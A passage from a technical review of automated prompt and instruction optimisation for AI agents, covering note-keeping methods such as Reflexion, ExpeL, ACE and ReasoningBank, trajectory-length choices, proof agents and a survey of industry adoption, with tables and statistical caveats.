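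Thirteen of the participants also explained their choices on the most divisive pairs. Those who stressed readability over polish on one half of the design requests nearly always did so on the other half (correlation 0.92). Preferences for light or dark colours were less stable (correlation 0.53), although only about seven people said enough about colour for this to be measured. A rule about readability may therefore carry over better than one about colour.

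The researchers then tested whether a few choices could predict what a new person would like. Twelve people wrote descriptions of their taste and made eight choices between existing screens. They then compared new screens for 20 requests that the system hadn't used before.

| How the system made each screen | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 41.3% |
| Written description added to the prompt | 47.5% |
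| The same, with a model choosing the best of 16 screens | 50.9% |
| The same 16 screens, ranked using the eight choices | 60.4% |

The ranking method gives more weight to earlier participants who made similar choices. Some of what it learned clearly carried over to new designs. In a separate test on existing data, the method predicted people's preferences with 61.1% accuracy before they had made any choices and 62.1% after eight. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from predicting what people generally like, and probably little of it from learning each person's taste.

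The second row of the table is the closest to instruction optimisation, since the description is reusable text in a prompt. This description helped a little, but nobody searched for a better wording. The study also covered single phone screens, not whole websites.

Choices may also be a poor way to learn from experts. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) asked 21 professional designers to give feedback in four ways, with about ten minutes for each. Other experts then looked at a sample of the resulting pairs of screens without knowing which screen the designer's feedback favoured.

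| Designer's feedback | Screens or pairs covered | Experts preferred the same screen |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two screens | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Comments attached to marks on the screen | 181 | 63.6% |
| Editing the design directly | 64 | 76.1% |

The first row is no better than chance. It is based on two reasonable drafts, while the other rows are based on a draft and an attempt to improve it, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, a designer who moves the clinic's phone number to the top of the page gives a reason that a simple choice leaves out. Wu and colleagues trained models on each kind of feedback and tested them on 210 new page descriptions. Training on marked comments and direct edits clearly improved the models, again by changing their weights.

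### From repaired pages to new websites

*Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) compares feedback used to repair existing websites with feedback used to help a model build new ones. Two models, Qwen 3.8 27B and Inkling Small, each built 100 websites. The feedback came from four sources: a model reading the code, an agent using the site, 24 people writing comments, and a model watching recordings of those people at work.

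A coding agent, rather than the people, repaired each site according to the criticism. The researchers then traced each faulty line to the step of the original run that wrote it and substituted the corrected line there, so that the run appeared to produce the better site from the start. They trained the models on these edited runs, then had the models build 14 new websites. The table shows how many tasks an agent could complete on the repaired sites and on the new ones.

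| Source of criticism | Inkling: repaired | Inkling: new | Qwen: repaired | Qwen: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 81% | 78.8% | 94% | 83.7% |
| Reading the code | 86% | 71.7% | 97% | 83.2% |
| Agent using the site | 86% | 82.6% | 95% | 89.7% |
| Recordings of people | 85% | 84.8% | 94% | 90.8% |
| People's written comments | 83% | 75.5% | 93% | 86.4% |

Criticism based on reading the code was the best or joint best for repairing sites, but the worst for building new ones. It listed about 15 faults per site, compared with two to four from the other sources, and many may have been specific to that site. The recordings barely affected Qwen's repaired sites but led to the best new ones. Li and colleagues didn't test instructions, but an optimiser that turned every comment on a page into a permanent rule might have the same problem as training on the code criticism.

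The differences on new sites are uncertain. For Inkling, the gain from recordings is 11 tasks out of 184. That is about one and a half standard errors even when the tasks are treated as independent, which many are not because they share a website. Human judges also rated the models trained on recordings highest, but the confidence intervals overlap. The sources also differed in how much criticism they provided, so the quality of the criticism may not explain all the differences.

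These experiments show that a model can learn from one set of designs and do better on another, but they all involve training weights or ranking finished screens. A literature search found no controlled test of instruction search on whole websites. *REprompt* (2026), a prompt optimiser for software development (not the travel-planning RePrompt), found that the earlier work it reviewed did not cover software development.

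A direct test would be to search for an instruction using one group of clients, then build sites for other clients under the old and new instructions, with the same number of revisions for each site. Programs could check the forms and links, and the clients could choose between the two sites without knowing which was which. If they preferred the new instruction's site 60% of the time, the test would need about 100 independent choices for that lead over an even split to equal two standard errors. If they preferred it 55% of the time, the test would need about 400.

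## Household and app tasks: accumulating notes from experience

An agent can keep written notes on what it learns and read them before its next attempt or task. The notes then work as an instruction that grows with experience. Unlike APE and GEPA, most note-keeping methods don't compare the new text with the old, so a bad lesson can stay in the notes and affect every later task.

### Retrying the same household task

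An early example is Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, who tested their method on ALFWorld's simulated household chores, such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. Each task runs like this:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. A program ends the attempt if the agent keeps repeating an action with the same result or takes more than 30 actions.
3. A model reads the failed attempt and writes down what went wrong and what to do instead.
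4. The program resets the house, and the agent tries again with its last three notes in the prompt.

In one common failure, the agent wrongly treated an object as picked up and then took many steps that depended on holding it. A note about this mistake almost always prevented it on later attempts.

The agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 rounds of retries. The notes helped, because when Shinn and colleagues let an agent retry without them, it stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points lower. This comparison matters because retrying alone can raise this kind of score a lot. An agent with an independent 40% chance of success on each attempt would solve 99.8% of tasks within 12 attempts.

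However, the agent retried the same tasks that its notes came from, so the score doesn't measure a reusable instruction.

### Lessons for other tasks

In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned such attempts into lessons for new tasks. Their agent first practises on training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it fails. GPT-4 then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, and looks for patterns across successes on different tasks. It can add a lesson, edit one, or vote one up or down. Each lesson starts with a score of two, and the program deletes it if the score reaches zero.

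On a new task, the agent receives all the lessons, along with records of successful runs on the most similar training tasks. It gets one attempt. These are the ALFWorld results with GPT-3.5 as the agent:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No notes | 40% |
| Reflexion, after three retries | 54% |
| ExpeL, lessons only | 50% |
| ExpeL, past runs only | 55% |
| ExpeL, both | 59% |

(PROMST's ALFWorld scores measured the share of sub-goals completed, so they aren't comparable with these.)

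One lesson was to consider where people normally use an item. With this advice, the agent looked for a pan on the stove first instead of searching the drawers and cupboards.

Past runs helped more than lessons in ALFWorld, where the agent has to get specific actions right. Lessons helped more on HotpotQA, perhaps because general advice about searching applies to many questions.

Choosing successful past runs at random instead of by similarity reduced the ALFWorld score to 42.5%, barely better than with no notes. When GPT-4 also received Reflexion's diagnoses while writing the lessons, the HotpotQA score fell from 39% to 29%, almost the same as without notes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some diagnoses described things that hadn't happened. A wrong diagnosis may waste one retry, but a general lesson based on it can affect every later task.

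### ACE: adding small entries

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) builds a longer set of notes called a playbook. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tested it mainly on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, plays three roles:

1. The generator attempts a task using the current playbook and points out which entries helped or misled it.
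2. The reflector reads the run and any feedback, and works out what to learn from it.
3. The curator turns these lessons into a few short entries.

An ordinary program then adds the entries to the playbook, updates counts of how often each entry was helpful or harmful, and merges near-duplicates.

ACE adds small entries because rewriting the whole text can destroy it. An earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, has a model rewrite all its notes at each update. In one AppWorld run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes. A search that tested each new version before accepting it could have rejected the shortened notes.

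The collapse is a single example, but a controlled comparison supports ACE's use of small updates. On AppWorld's normal test tasks, ACE gained 17.0 points with them and only 3.6 without them.

The next table shows how much ACE depends on feedback. FiNER involves labelling items in financial reports, and Formula involves financial calculations. Each AppWorld figure is the average of four completion rates.

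| Method | Correct answers available while learning | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | – | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA | Yes | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE, fixed before the test | Yes | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, fixed before the test | No | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| ACE, updated during the test | No | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

On AppWorld, ACE did almost as well without being given the correct answers, because running the code provides feedback. If the agent calls an app incorrectly, it gets an error message. A wrong label in a financial report produces no error, so the reflector has to guess whether the answer was right. On FiNER, without the correct answers, ACE gained almost nothing when the playbook was fixed and made the model worse when the playbook kept updating.

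ACE scored 59.5 on AppWorld using a playbook it had already built on training tasks. When it started without one, it scored 56.1, which reduces its lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet, which scored 51.9, from 7.6 points to 4.2.

ACE can tolerate some bad lessons. When the researchers had the reflector write deliberately harmful lessons at every fifth step, FiNER accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. With harmful lessons at every step, it fell to 66.7%, below the score without notes. In the first test, though, good lessons from the other steps could offset the harmful ones. A reflector that repeatedly makes the same plausible mistake could do more damage.

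Building the playbook takes relatively few tokens because ACE doesn't test candidates on validation tasks. One pass through the AppWorld training tasks took 39 million input tokens, compared with 204 million for GEPA, though the accuracy results allowed up to five passes, which would take more. When using the playbook, the agent processed about 366,000 input tokens per task, more than twice as many as with GEPA's instruction, although caching cut the cost of ACE's input by 83%.

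### ReasoningBank: choosing notes for each task

An agent with a long playbook reads every entry, including those about unrelated tasks. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent only the notes that seem relevant to the current task. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes up to three notes. Each has a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation of a strategy to use or a mistake to avoid.

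For a new task, the program converts the request into an embedding and finds the earlier run with the most similar request. By default, it adds the notes from that one run to the agent's instruction. The agent must say at each step whether it will use them.

The main test used 684 WebArena tasks on shopping, administration, coding and forum sites. The agent worked through them one after another without receiving the correct answers.

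| Agent | No notes | ReasoningBank | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 9.7 → 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 8.8 → 7.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 8.0 → 7.3 |

If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of each difference is about 2.7 points, so the gains for the two Gemini models are probably real, while the gain for Claude is less certain. The agent attempts each task before it has any notes from that task, so the score measures learning across tasks, unlike Reflexion's score.

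Notes from failed runs seemed to help. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.5% with notes from successful runs alone and 49.7% when notes from failed runs were added, a difference of about six tasks out of 187.

On the shopping tasks, the model correctly judged whether it had succeeded only 72.7% of the time. In simulations, the results changed little when this accuracy ranged from 70% to 90%. This may be because a note such as "check the filters before answering" is useful whether or not the run that produced it succeeded.

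Retrieval can still choose the wrong notes. "Move a mug to a shelf" and "wash a mug, then move it to a shelf" sound similar, but advice for the first task leaves out the washing. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), whose method retrieves whole past runs, reports that missing or poorly matched runs can make an agent worse on new tasks. It also reports that learning from its own failures helps an agent only in some environments.

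### Notes that make the agent worse

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, tested whether ACE reliably writes useful playbooks. They used three open models on AppWorld, ALFWorld and the shopping test WebShop. For each of 11 combinations of model, test and feedback, they built three playbooks from the same training tasks in different orders.

Some playbooks helped a lot. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first ALFWorld playbook raised the success rate from 74.9% to 97.5%. On AppWorld, the same model scored 78.4% without a playbook, and 82.5%, 58.9% and 30.0% with three playbooks built with detailed feedback. When the reflector was told only whether each task had passed, all three playbooks lowered the score, the worst by 69.6 points. Averaged over all 11 combinations, agents scored 51.2% with their playbooks and 54.4% without them.

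In the original ACE experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 started at 63.7% on AppWorld's normal tasks, which left more room for improvement than the Qwen model had at 78.4%. The Qwen model's score also had further to fall. The difference in starting scores doesn't explain why playbooks from the same tasks differed so much.

One harmful rule told the agent to always give an answer when it marked an AppWorld task as complete, but many tasks don't ask for one. With rules like this in the prompt, the agent gave an unwanted answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without such rules. The reflector marked the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful.

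This is a credit-assignment problem. The rule applies at the end of every run, so the runs the reflector receives can show the agent following the rule and then succeeding, but not what would have happened without it. The reflector didn't write this rule when it also received the results of individual checks, which show what the agent got wrong.

The helpful and harmful counts were therefore a poor guide to which lessons to delete. Across 81 groups of lessons, the counts correlated at only 0.21 with the groups' measured effects. Neither keeping the lessons with the best counts (an average of 50.9%) nor choosing those most similar to the task (50.0%) was better than using the whole playbook.

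Even correct lessons can become harmful as a model keeps revising them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this by giving GPT-5.4 correct solutions to visual puzzles to learn from. On 33 puzzles it could solve at least sometimes without notes, its average accuracy fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates to its notes.

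They then changed what the model could do when it updated its notes:

| What each update allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewriting existing notes | 43.2% |
| Adding notes while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Adding and deleting notes, but not rewriting them | 64.0% |
| Adding notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| No notes, only records of past runs | 76.6% |

These results support ACE's decision to add entries instead of rewriting them. They also show that this solves only part of the problem, because old mistakes can influence new notes and even the first summary leaves out useful details.

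The same study compared ACE with simply giving the agent records of the past runs. These are the ALFWorld success rates:

| Agent | No notes | Records of past runs | ACE with correct answers | ACE without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 90% | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 81% | 56% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 92% | 83% | 73% |

ACE beat the full set of records in only 2 of 14 comparisons across ALFWorld and AppWorld. ExpeL's earlier ALFWorld results were similar, with past runs helping more than lessons. But records take up a lot of space, and an agent that works for months can't reread them all before every task.

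Playbooks can also become too long. ACE's design includes removing old or unhelpful entries, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) found that the published code added entries without pruning them effectively, and limited the playbook to 100 entries. On FiNER, ACE did just as well with a limit of 10,000 tokens as with 100,000, so much of the extra text may be unnecessary.

An average score can hide a later decline. In *Is One Score Enough?* (2026), most note-keeping methods raised average accuracy over a sequence of tasks, but some did well early and then got worse. A developer who looks only at the average could keep updating notes that have stopped helping.

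### Testing notes before using them

Pham and colleagues propose measuring whether lessons help by leaving some of them out at random. Their method, Randomized Block Curation (RBC), divides a playbook into eight groups of related lessons. On each practice task, it includes each group with a probability of one half. The estimated effect of group j is then

θⱼ = E[y | group j included] − E[y | group j left out]

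where y is the score on a task. Because the choice is random, the tasks with and without a group are comparable on average, and the same runs can test all eight groups at once.

The method tests lessons in groups because the effect of a single lesson is usually too small to measure. With pass-or-fail scores and 400 practice runs, the standard error of θⱼ can be as high as five points, so a one-point gain from a lesson would be hard to distinguish from random variation.

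RBC keeps the groups that seem to help, up to 40% of the playbook's length. It shortens three playbooks this way, then uses new practice runs to choose between the shortened versions, the full versions and no playbook. The table shows some of the ACE results, along with a simpler method that chooses only between the three full playbooks and none.

| Model and test | No playbook | Average full playbook | Best full playbook or none | RBC |
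|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B, AppWorld, pass/fail feedback | 78.4 | 19.2 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen 27B, AppWorld, detailed feedback | 78.4 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 84.3 |
| Qwen 27B, ALFWorld | 74.9 | 89.7 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Qwen 9B, WebShop | 43.8 | 32.4 | 43.8 | 49.6 |
| Average of all 11 combinations | 54.4 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 67.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from testing whole playbooks and having the option to use none. Measuring the groups adds about one point on average, but more when playbooks grow long. After up to ten passes through the training tasks, the Qwen 27B model scored 46.6% on AppWorld with its full playbooks and 84.9% with RBC's selection.

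This brings back much of the work that ACE avoided, because a developer has to build several playbooks and run the agent on practice tasks that a program can score. The practice tasks must also resemble the real ones. When the researchers applied RBC to Dynamic Cheatsheet, the notes it chose for two AppWorld agents lowered their scores by 4.5 and 7.1 points compared with having no notes. They attribute this largely to AppWorld's practice tasks, which came from a different set than the test tasks.

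## Games, terminal work and formal proofs: how much of a trajectory to use

GEPA, ACE and most of the other methods above have a model read records of past runs and decide what to change, so someone must first choose how much of those records to give it. A terminal agent, which works by typing commands into a computer, produces long records. In one experiment below, the records of 35 runs totalled about 1.1 million tokens, more than the optimiser model could read at once.

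Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, examine this decision and two others that published work rarely spells out:

- The starting artifact is the text or program that the search begins with, along with the choice of which parts the optimiser model may edit.
- The credit horizon is the number of steps of each trajectory that the optimiser model sees.
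- The batch size is the number of separate trials it sees before each update.

In most of the experiments, the optimiser model edits code: a data-analysis program, a game-playing program or an agent's harness. Only one experiment optimises a prompt. The others use the same loop of running, scoring and revising, but they are indirect evidence about optimising instructions.

### Where the search starts

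The first experiment used two competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build predictive models. One is about house prices and the other about the passengers of a fictional spaceship. In one condition, the optimiser model started with a single function that did all the work. In the other, it started with separate functions for preparing the data, selecting features, training and predicting. Both conditions used the same written guidance. Nie and colleagues ran each search five times, and the optimiser model made 20 revisions each time.

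| Task and measure | One function | Several functions |
|---|---|---|
| House prices: leaderboard entries beaten, average run | 64.1% | 43.8% |
| House prices: leaderboard entries beaten, best run | 75.6% | 54.6% |
| Spaceship: leaderboard entries beaten, best run | 72.7% | 86.6% |
| Spaceship: accuracy, average run | 79.65% | 79.69% |

The better starting program differed between the two tasks, but the average difference was clear only for house prices. On the spaceship task, the best runs scored 80.00% and 80.43%. This small gap makes a difference of 14 percentage points on the leaderboard because so many competitors have nearly equal scores. The best score from five runs also depends partly on luck.

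The searches could also overfit. In one run on the spaceship task, the optimiser model drifted towards programs that fitted the training data better but generalised worse, even though each revision trained a new predictive model from scratch. Chen found something similar with prompts for LiveBench-Math, where tripling the search from 620 to 1,860 rollouts raised validation accuracy but lowered test accuracy.

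### How many steps the optimiser sees

In the second experiment, the optimiser model wrote Python programs to play eight Atari games. Each program received a list of the objects on screen and their positions, and returned a move. In the one-step condition, the optimiser model revised the program after seeing a single move and its immediate reward. In the multi-step condition, it saw 25 to 400 steps before each revision, depending on the game. Nie and colleagues then tested the finished programs over thousands of steps.

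Longer traces gave better programs in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while single steps worked better in Freeway, Enduro, Q\*bert and Seaquest. The researchers suggest this is because a shot in Space Invaders is rewarded only later, while in Freeway the immediate reward is a good enough guide. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. We would also expect a four-four split if trace length made no consistent difference.

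Still, it is surprising that one-step updates worked at all. Each search made 20 or 30 updates, so the one-step Freeway program drew on about 30 moves, compared with about 3,000 for the multi-step version. The optimiser model probably relied mostly on prior knowledge of the games. It also received hints that the researchers had written for different score levels, such as advice to improve the paddle's position.

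The programs reached their best scores in a median of 8 minutes, compared with 219 and 292 minutes for two standard reinforcement learning methods. But their median score was 44% of human level, while the other methods reached 108% and 72%.

### How many trials per update

The prompt experiment used eight tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. The optimiser model edited a prompt and a short function that extracts the answer from the reply. It received one, three or five examples from a fixed set of 15 training examples before each of 15 updates. Nie and colleagues repeated each search three times. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions for four of the tasks, and the average over all eight.

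| Task | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Recommendation | 88.9% | 68.3% | 81.0% |
| Disambiguation QA | 53.7% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 38.9% | 20.0% |
| Causal Understanding | 37.5% | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| Average of eight tasks | 37.4% | 32.4% | 35.7% |

Larger batches often improved validation accuracy faster at first, then stopped helping. One example per update was best on three tasks, three examples on another three, and five on the remaining two. It may be surprising that five wasn't best more often, because the optimiser model sees five times as much evidence per update as it does with one example, and should be less likely to write a rule that fits only one question.

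The best batch size also depends on more than the task, so a developer can't look it up by task type. On Causal Understanding, five examples per update worked best in the main experiment, but with a modified DSPy optimiser, accuracy fell from 47.2% with one example to 27.8% with five. Each setting had only three searches, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

### All three choices in a terminal agent

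Nie and colleagues then varied all three choices together. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the harness of a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent that carried out terminal tasks from the TBLite benchmark. The harness started either as a single file or as four modules. Sonnet saw 1, 5 or all 35 training tasks per update, and 10%, 50% or 100% of each trajectory. The researchers ran one search for each of the 18 combinations. They tested every finished harness once on 15 TBLite tasks and 15 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which the search hadn't used.

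TBLite scores ranged from 0.333 to 0.800. The highest came from a single-file starting harness, five tasks per update and half of each trajectory. Changing any one of these choices lowered the score by at least 0.33. The researchers conclude that the result is sensitive to all three, most of all to the starting harness.

The data don't support such a strong conclusion. If all 18 harnesses had the same true success rate, scores on 15 tasks would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of up to 13 points. The actual standard deviation was 11. The comparison also starts from the highest of the 18 scores, which is probably lucky, so almost any change would appear to do harm.

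Averaging over all the searches that share a setting reduces the noise:

| Setting | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Single file | 0.526 | 0.237 |
| Four modules | 0.541 | 0.230 |
| 1 task per update | 0.467 | 0.200 |
| 5 tasks per update | 0.567 | 0.244 |
| 35 tasks per update | 0.567 | 0.256 |
| 10% of each trajectory | 0.533 | 0.222 |
| 50% of each trajectory | 0.600 | 0.256 |
| 100% of each trajectory | 0.467 | 0.222 |

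The two starting harnesses did equally well. Updating after a single task gave the lowest average on both benchmarks, and using half a trajectory gave the highest. The largest gap, between half and whole trajectories on TBLite, is about two standard errors. Because it is the largest of several comparisons, it is only weak evidence that whole trajectories distract the optimiser model.

It is also unclear how much the optimisation helped. The four-module harness scored 0.600 on TBLite before any changes, while its nine optimised versions averaged 0.541.

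### Dividing a fixed budget between trials and steps

Longer traces leave less room for other trials. If the optimiser model sees B tasks and L steps from each, the number of tokens it has to read is approximately

C ≈ K + B · (F + sL)

where K is the length of the program being edited, F is the fixed text for each task, such as its description, and s is the length of one logged step. Nie and colleagues estimate these from about ten trial runs. They then calculate the ratio ρ = F / s, which is the number of steps that take up as much space as one task's fixed text.

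On TBLite, ρ was about 12 and traces of about eight steps worked well, so the researchers set the target length at two-thirds of ρ:

L\* = ⅔ρ

Each trial then takes up F + ⅔F, or five-thirds the length of its fixed text, whatever the total budget, so a larger budget allows more trials but not longer traces. Suppose the program is 5,000 tokens long, each task's fixed text is 2,400 and each step is 200. The rule gives eight steps and 4,000 tokens per trial, so a budget of 65,000 tokens has room for 15 trials and one of 125,000 has room for 30.

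The researchers tested whether the same fraction would work on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. ρ was about 76 there, which gives a target of 51 steps. At each of five budgets, they tried three combinations of tasks and steps, and the rule picked the one whose number of steps was closest to the target.

| Budget in tokens | Rule's choice | Its score | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
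| 60,000 | 2 tasks, 56 steps | 0.229 | 0.237 |
| 100,000 | 4 tasks, 48 steps | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| 170,000 | 6 tasks, 56 steps | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| 285,000 | 11 tasks, 52 steps | 0.216 | 0.224 |
| 480,000 | 19 tasks, 48 steps | 0.267 | 0.267 |

On average, the rule's choice scored 0.3 points below the best of the three. Always taking the longest traces scored 2.9 points below the best, and always taking the most tasks scored 3.1 below. Picking the combination with the highest validation score, which is what most developers would do, also scored 2.9 points below. The validation set had only 20 tasks, and at the smallest budget the combination that scored highest on it did worst on the test.

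These differences are small. With 53 test tasks, a lead of 2.6 points is about one and a half tasks. The rule also selected the middle of three options every time, so the result mainly shows that a moderate trace length is safer than either extreme. The reverse test was less successful, because a rule calibrated on DeepSWE also gave about eight steps for TBLite, where its choices averaged 3.8 points below the best. At 65,000 tokens, 13 tasks with eight steps each scored 0.441, while six tasks with 31 steps scored 0.626. The rule is still a practical starting point for a developer who can't test many combinations, since it needs only a token count from a few runs.

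### Choosing the relevant steps

A fixed horizon keeps or discards steps by their position, but a failure can appear many steps after its cause. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects steps by relevance instead. Its method, STRACE, has a model read the agent's source code and map which modules use the output of which others. STRACE groups failed runs by type and keeps a few from each group. In each of these runs, it works backwards from the visible error and keeps only the steps that could have influenced that error.

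In one batch of 25 failed runs, STRACE traced 12 to an earlier module than the one where the error appeared. On tasks that require proving Rust programs correct, it raised an expert-designed agent's success rate from 42.5% to 58.5%, compared with 47.2% for GEPA.

However, selecting the relevant steps contributed little of this. In a separate test on 50 tasks, the full method succeeded on 56%. The success rate was 54%, one task fewer, whether the optimiser model saw only the current step or the whole trajectory. Whole trajectories did cost twice as much to process ($5.93 against $2.96). Selecting which failed runs the optimiser model read about mattered more. Without that selection, the success rate fell to 46% and the cost rose to $8.45.

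The optimiser model can also choose what to read. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), an agent examines the trajectories, stored as files in a folder, and writes a report on each task. The model that edits the harness starts from an overview of these reports and opens the original messages when it needs to check a claim.

### Proof agents: examples against rewritten instructions

Formal proofs should suit automatic optimisation, because a program checks every step and so leaves no doubt about whether a proof succeeded. In Rocq, a system for writing such proofs, the user applies one command at a time, and each command turns the current goal into simpler ones until nothing is left to prove. In *ROCQSMITH*, Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues (2026) tested several optimisers on a simple agent that works this way. They used 60 theorems for training and 150 for testing, with GPT-4.1 and at most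 20 tool calls per theorem.

They built the agent in two software frameworks, DSPy and Koog. This table leaves out a Koog version that didn't write down its reasoning.

| Agent and optimiser | Search time | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| DSPy agent, not optimised | – | 19% |
| With BootstrapFewShot | 45 minutes | 40% |
| With MIPROv2 | 12 hours | 43% |
| With SIMBA | 14 hours | 43% |
| With GEPA | 32 hours | 17% |
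| Koog agent, not optimised | – | 20% |
| With BootstrapFewShot | 45 minutes | 33% |
| With ReasoningBank | 6 hours | 25% |
| With ACE | 6 hours | 17% |
| Agent code written by ADAS | 70 hours | 17% |
| Agent designed by hand | – | 53% |

BootstrapFewShot, the simplest of these methods, runs the agent on the training theorems and copies up to four successful runs into the prompt as examples. MIPROv2 and SIMBA scored three points higher on the DSPy agent, but this difference is within the noise on 150 theorems, and they took at least 16 times as long. Kozyrev and colleagues suggest that much of the gain from these two methods also came from successful examples rather than better instructions. GEPA, which rewrote only the instruction, did not improve the agent's score.

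Examples probably did well here because they avoid credit assignment. The proof checker has already confirmed that each run worked, so no model has to diagnose a failure or turn it into a general rule. A complete run also shows exact commands and tool calls, which are hard to describe in words. The method needs only four successful runs, and an agent that proves a fifth of theorems would produce about a dozen from the 60. This agrees with results from ALFWorld, where records of past runs often helped more than the lessons a model drew from them.

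ReasoningBank searches for notes from similar tasks, but at first the agent's input was only a theorem's name and a file path, which give little information about the proof. Kozyrev and colleagues note that such methods may need extra engineering before they work on proofs. ACE put up to 200 notes into the prompt, many of them probably irrelevant to the theorem.

Examples aren't always the best choice. For the Koog agent that didn't write down its reasoning, ReasoningBank reached 17%, compared with 13% for examples. On the Rust proofs in the STRACE study, adding examples lowered the success rate from 42.5% to 39.6%, while GEPA raised it. Neither change is much larger than chance would produce, but a few successful runs may have helped the Rust agent less because it already had 16 specialised modules and a loop for repairing failed proofs. Examples of long runs also take up a lot of the context,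 which is why Kozyrev and colleagues stopped at four.

No optimiser matched the hand-designed agent, which has separate components for planning, criticising its own work and looking up similar proofs when it gets stuck. A search over prompts can't add these components because they are part of the harness. ADAS can add them because it writes the agent's code, but it produced brittle programs with rules specific to the training theorems.

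### What the 9% figure counts

Nie and colleagues believe that few companies use automated optimisation because it is hard to set up. They report that only 9% of surveyed agents used any form of it, "including simple LLM-assisted prompt tuning".

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of how developers wrote their agents' system prompts. Among 53 agents in production or pilot use, 34% had prompts written by hand, 45% had prompts that people wrote with help from a language model, and 9% (five agents) used a prompt optimiser such as DSPy. The question didn't cover automatic changes to an agent's code or harness.

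Five out of 53 is a rough estimate. Even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. It wasn't random, because the researchers recruited people through events at Berkeley, professional networks and social media. The answers date from July to October 2025, so adoption may have changed since. Adoption was similarly low in the same study's interviews, where only one of 20 teams had explored automated optimisation.

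Nie and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their experiments show at most that the set-up affects the result, not that it deters companies. Trajectory length is also unlikely to be the main obstacle for most of these teams, because 68% of agents in the survey took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five.

Pan and colleagues report that the teams they interviewed wanted methods they could control, understand and change quickly. They speculate that an optimiser would add engineering work. Some teams kept old models running because newer ones broke their existing prompts. Optimised instructions could also break when the model changes, as the poor transfer of PROMST's prompts between models suggests.

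A more basic obstacle is the lack of a score. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected results, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions. In the survey, 74% of respondents had people check the agent's work. A search that needs thousands of scored rollouts can't start under these conditions. Dropbox's *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* describes first using DSPy to improve automated judges until their scores better matched a small set of human ratings, and only then using the judges to optimise the chat agent's system prompt. Dropbox reports significantly fewer incomplete answers as a result. Of the explanations for low adoption, the lack of a score has the most direct support, although the survey doesn't show that teams with test tasks use optimisers more often.

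Some teams may also have little to gain. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) tested four families of optimisers on strong reasoning models and found no improvement. Three of five searches without safeguards produced worse prompts. A team that got such a result would have good reason to go back to writing prompts by hand.

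## Agents that read whole logs and rewrite the instruction

In the terminal experiments, someone had to choose in advance how many runs and steps the optimiser model would see. A coding agent can write and run its own programs, so it can make that choice as it works. It can count how often each kind of failure occurs and read only the runs that look informative. In 2026, several research groups gave such an agent the whole job of improving an instruction. Most let it keep running tests, but one tried to do without new runs.

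### One pass through a fixed set of runs

*Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Coding-Agent Skill Distillation (CASD). A skill is a text file of procedures that developers add to an agent's prompt, so improving one is a form of instruction optimisation. CASD starts from a file of scored trajectories that the target model produced under its original instruction. A coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, receives this file and a one-paragraph request for rules that would make a future agent more accurate and efficient. It chooses how to analyse the trajectories. The skill file it writes becomes the new instruction without an acceptance test.

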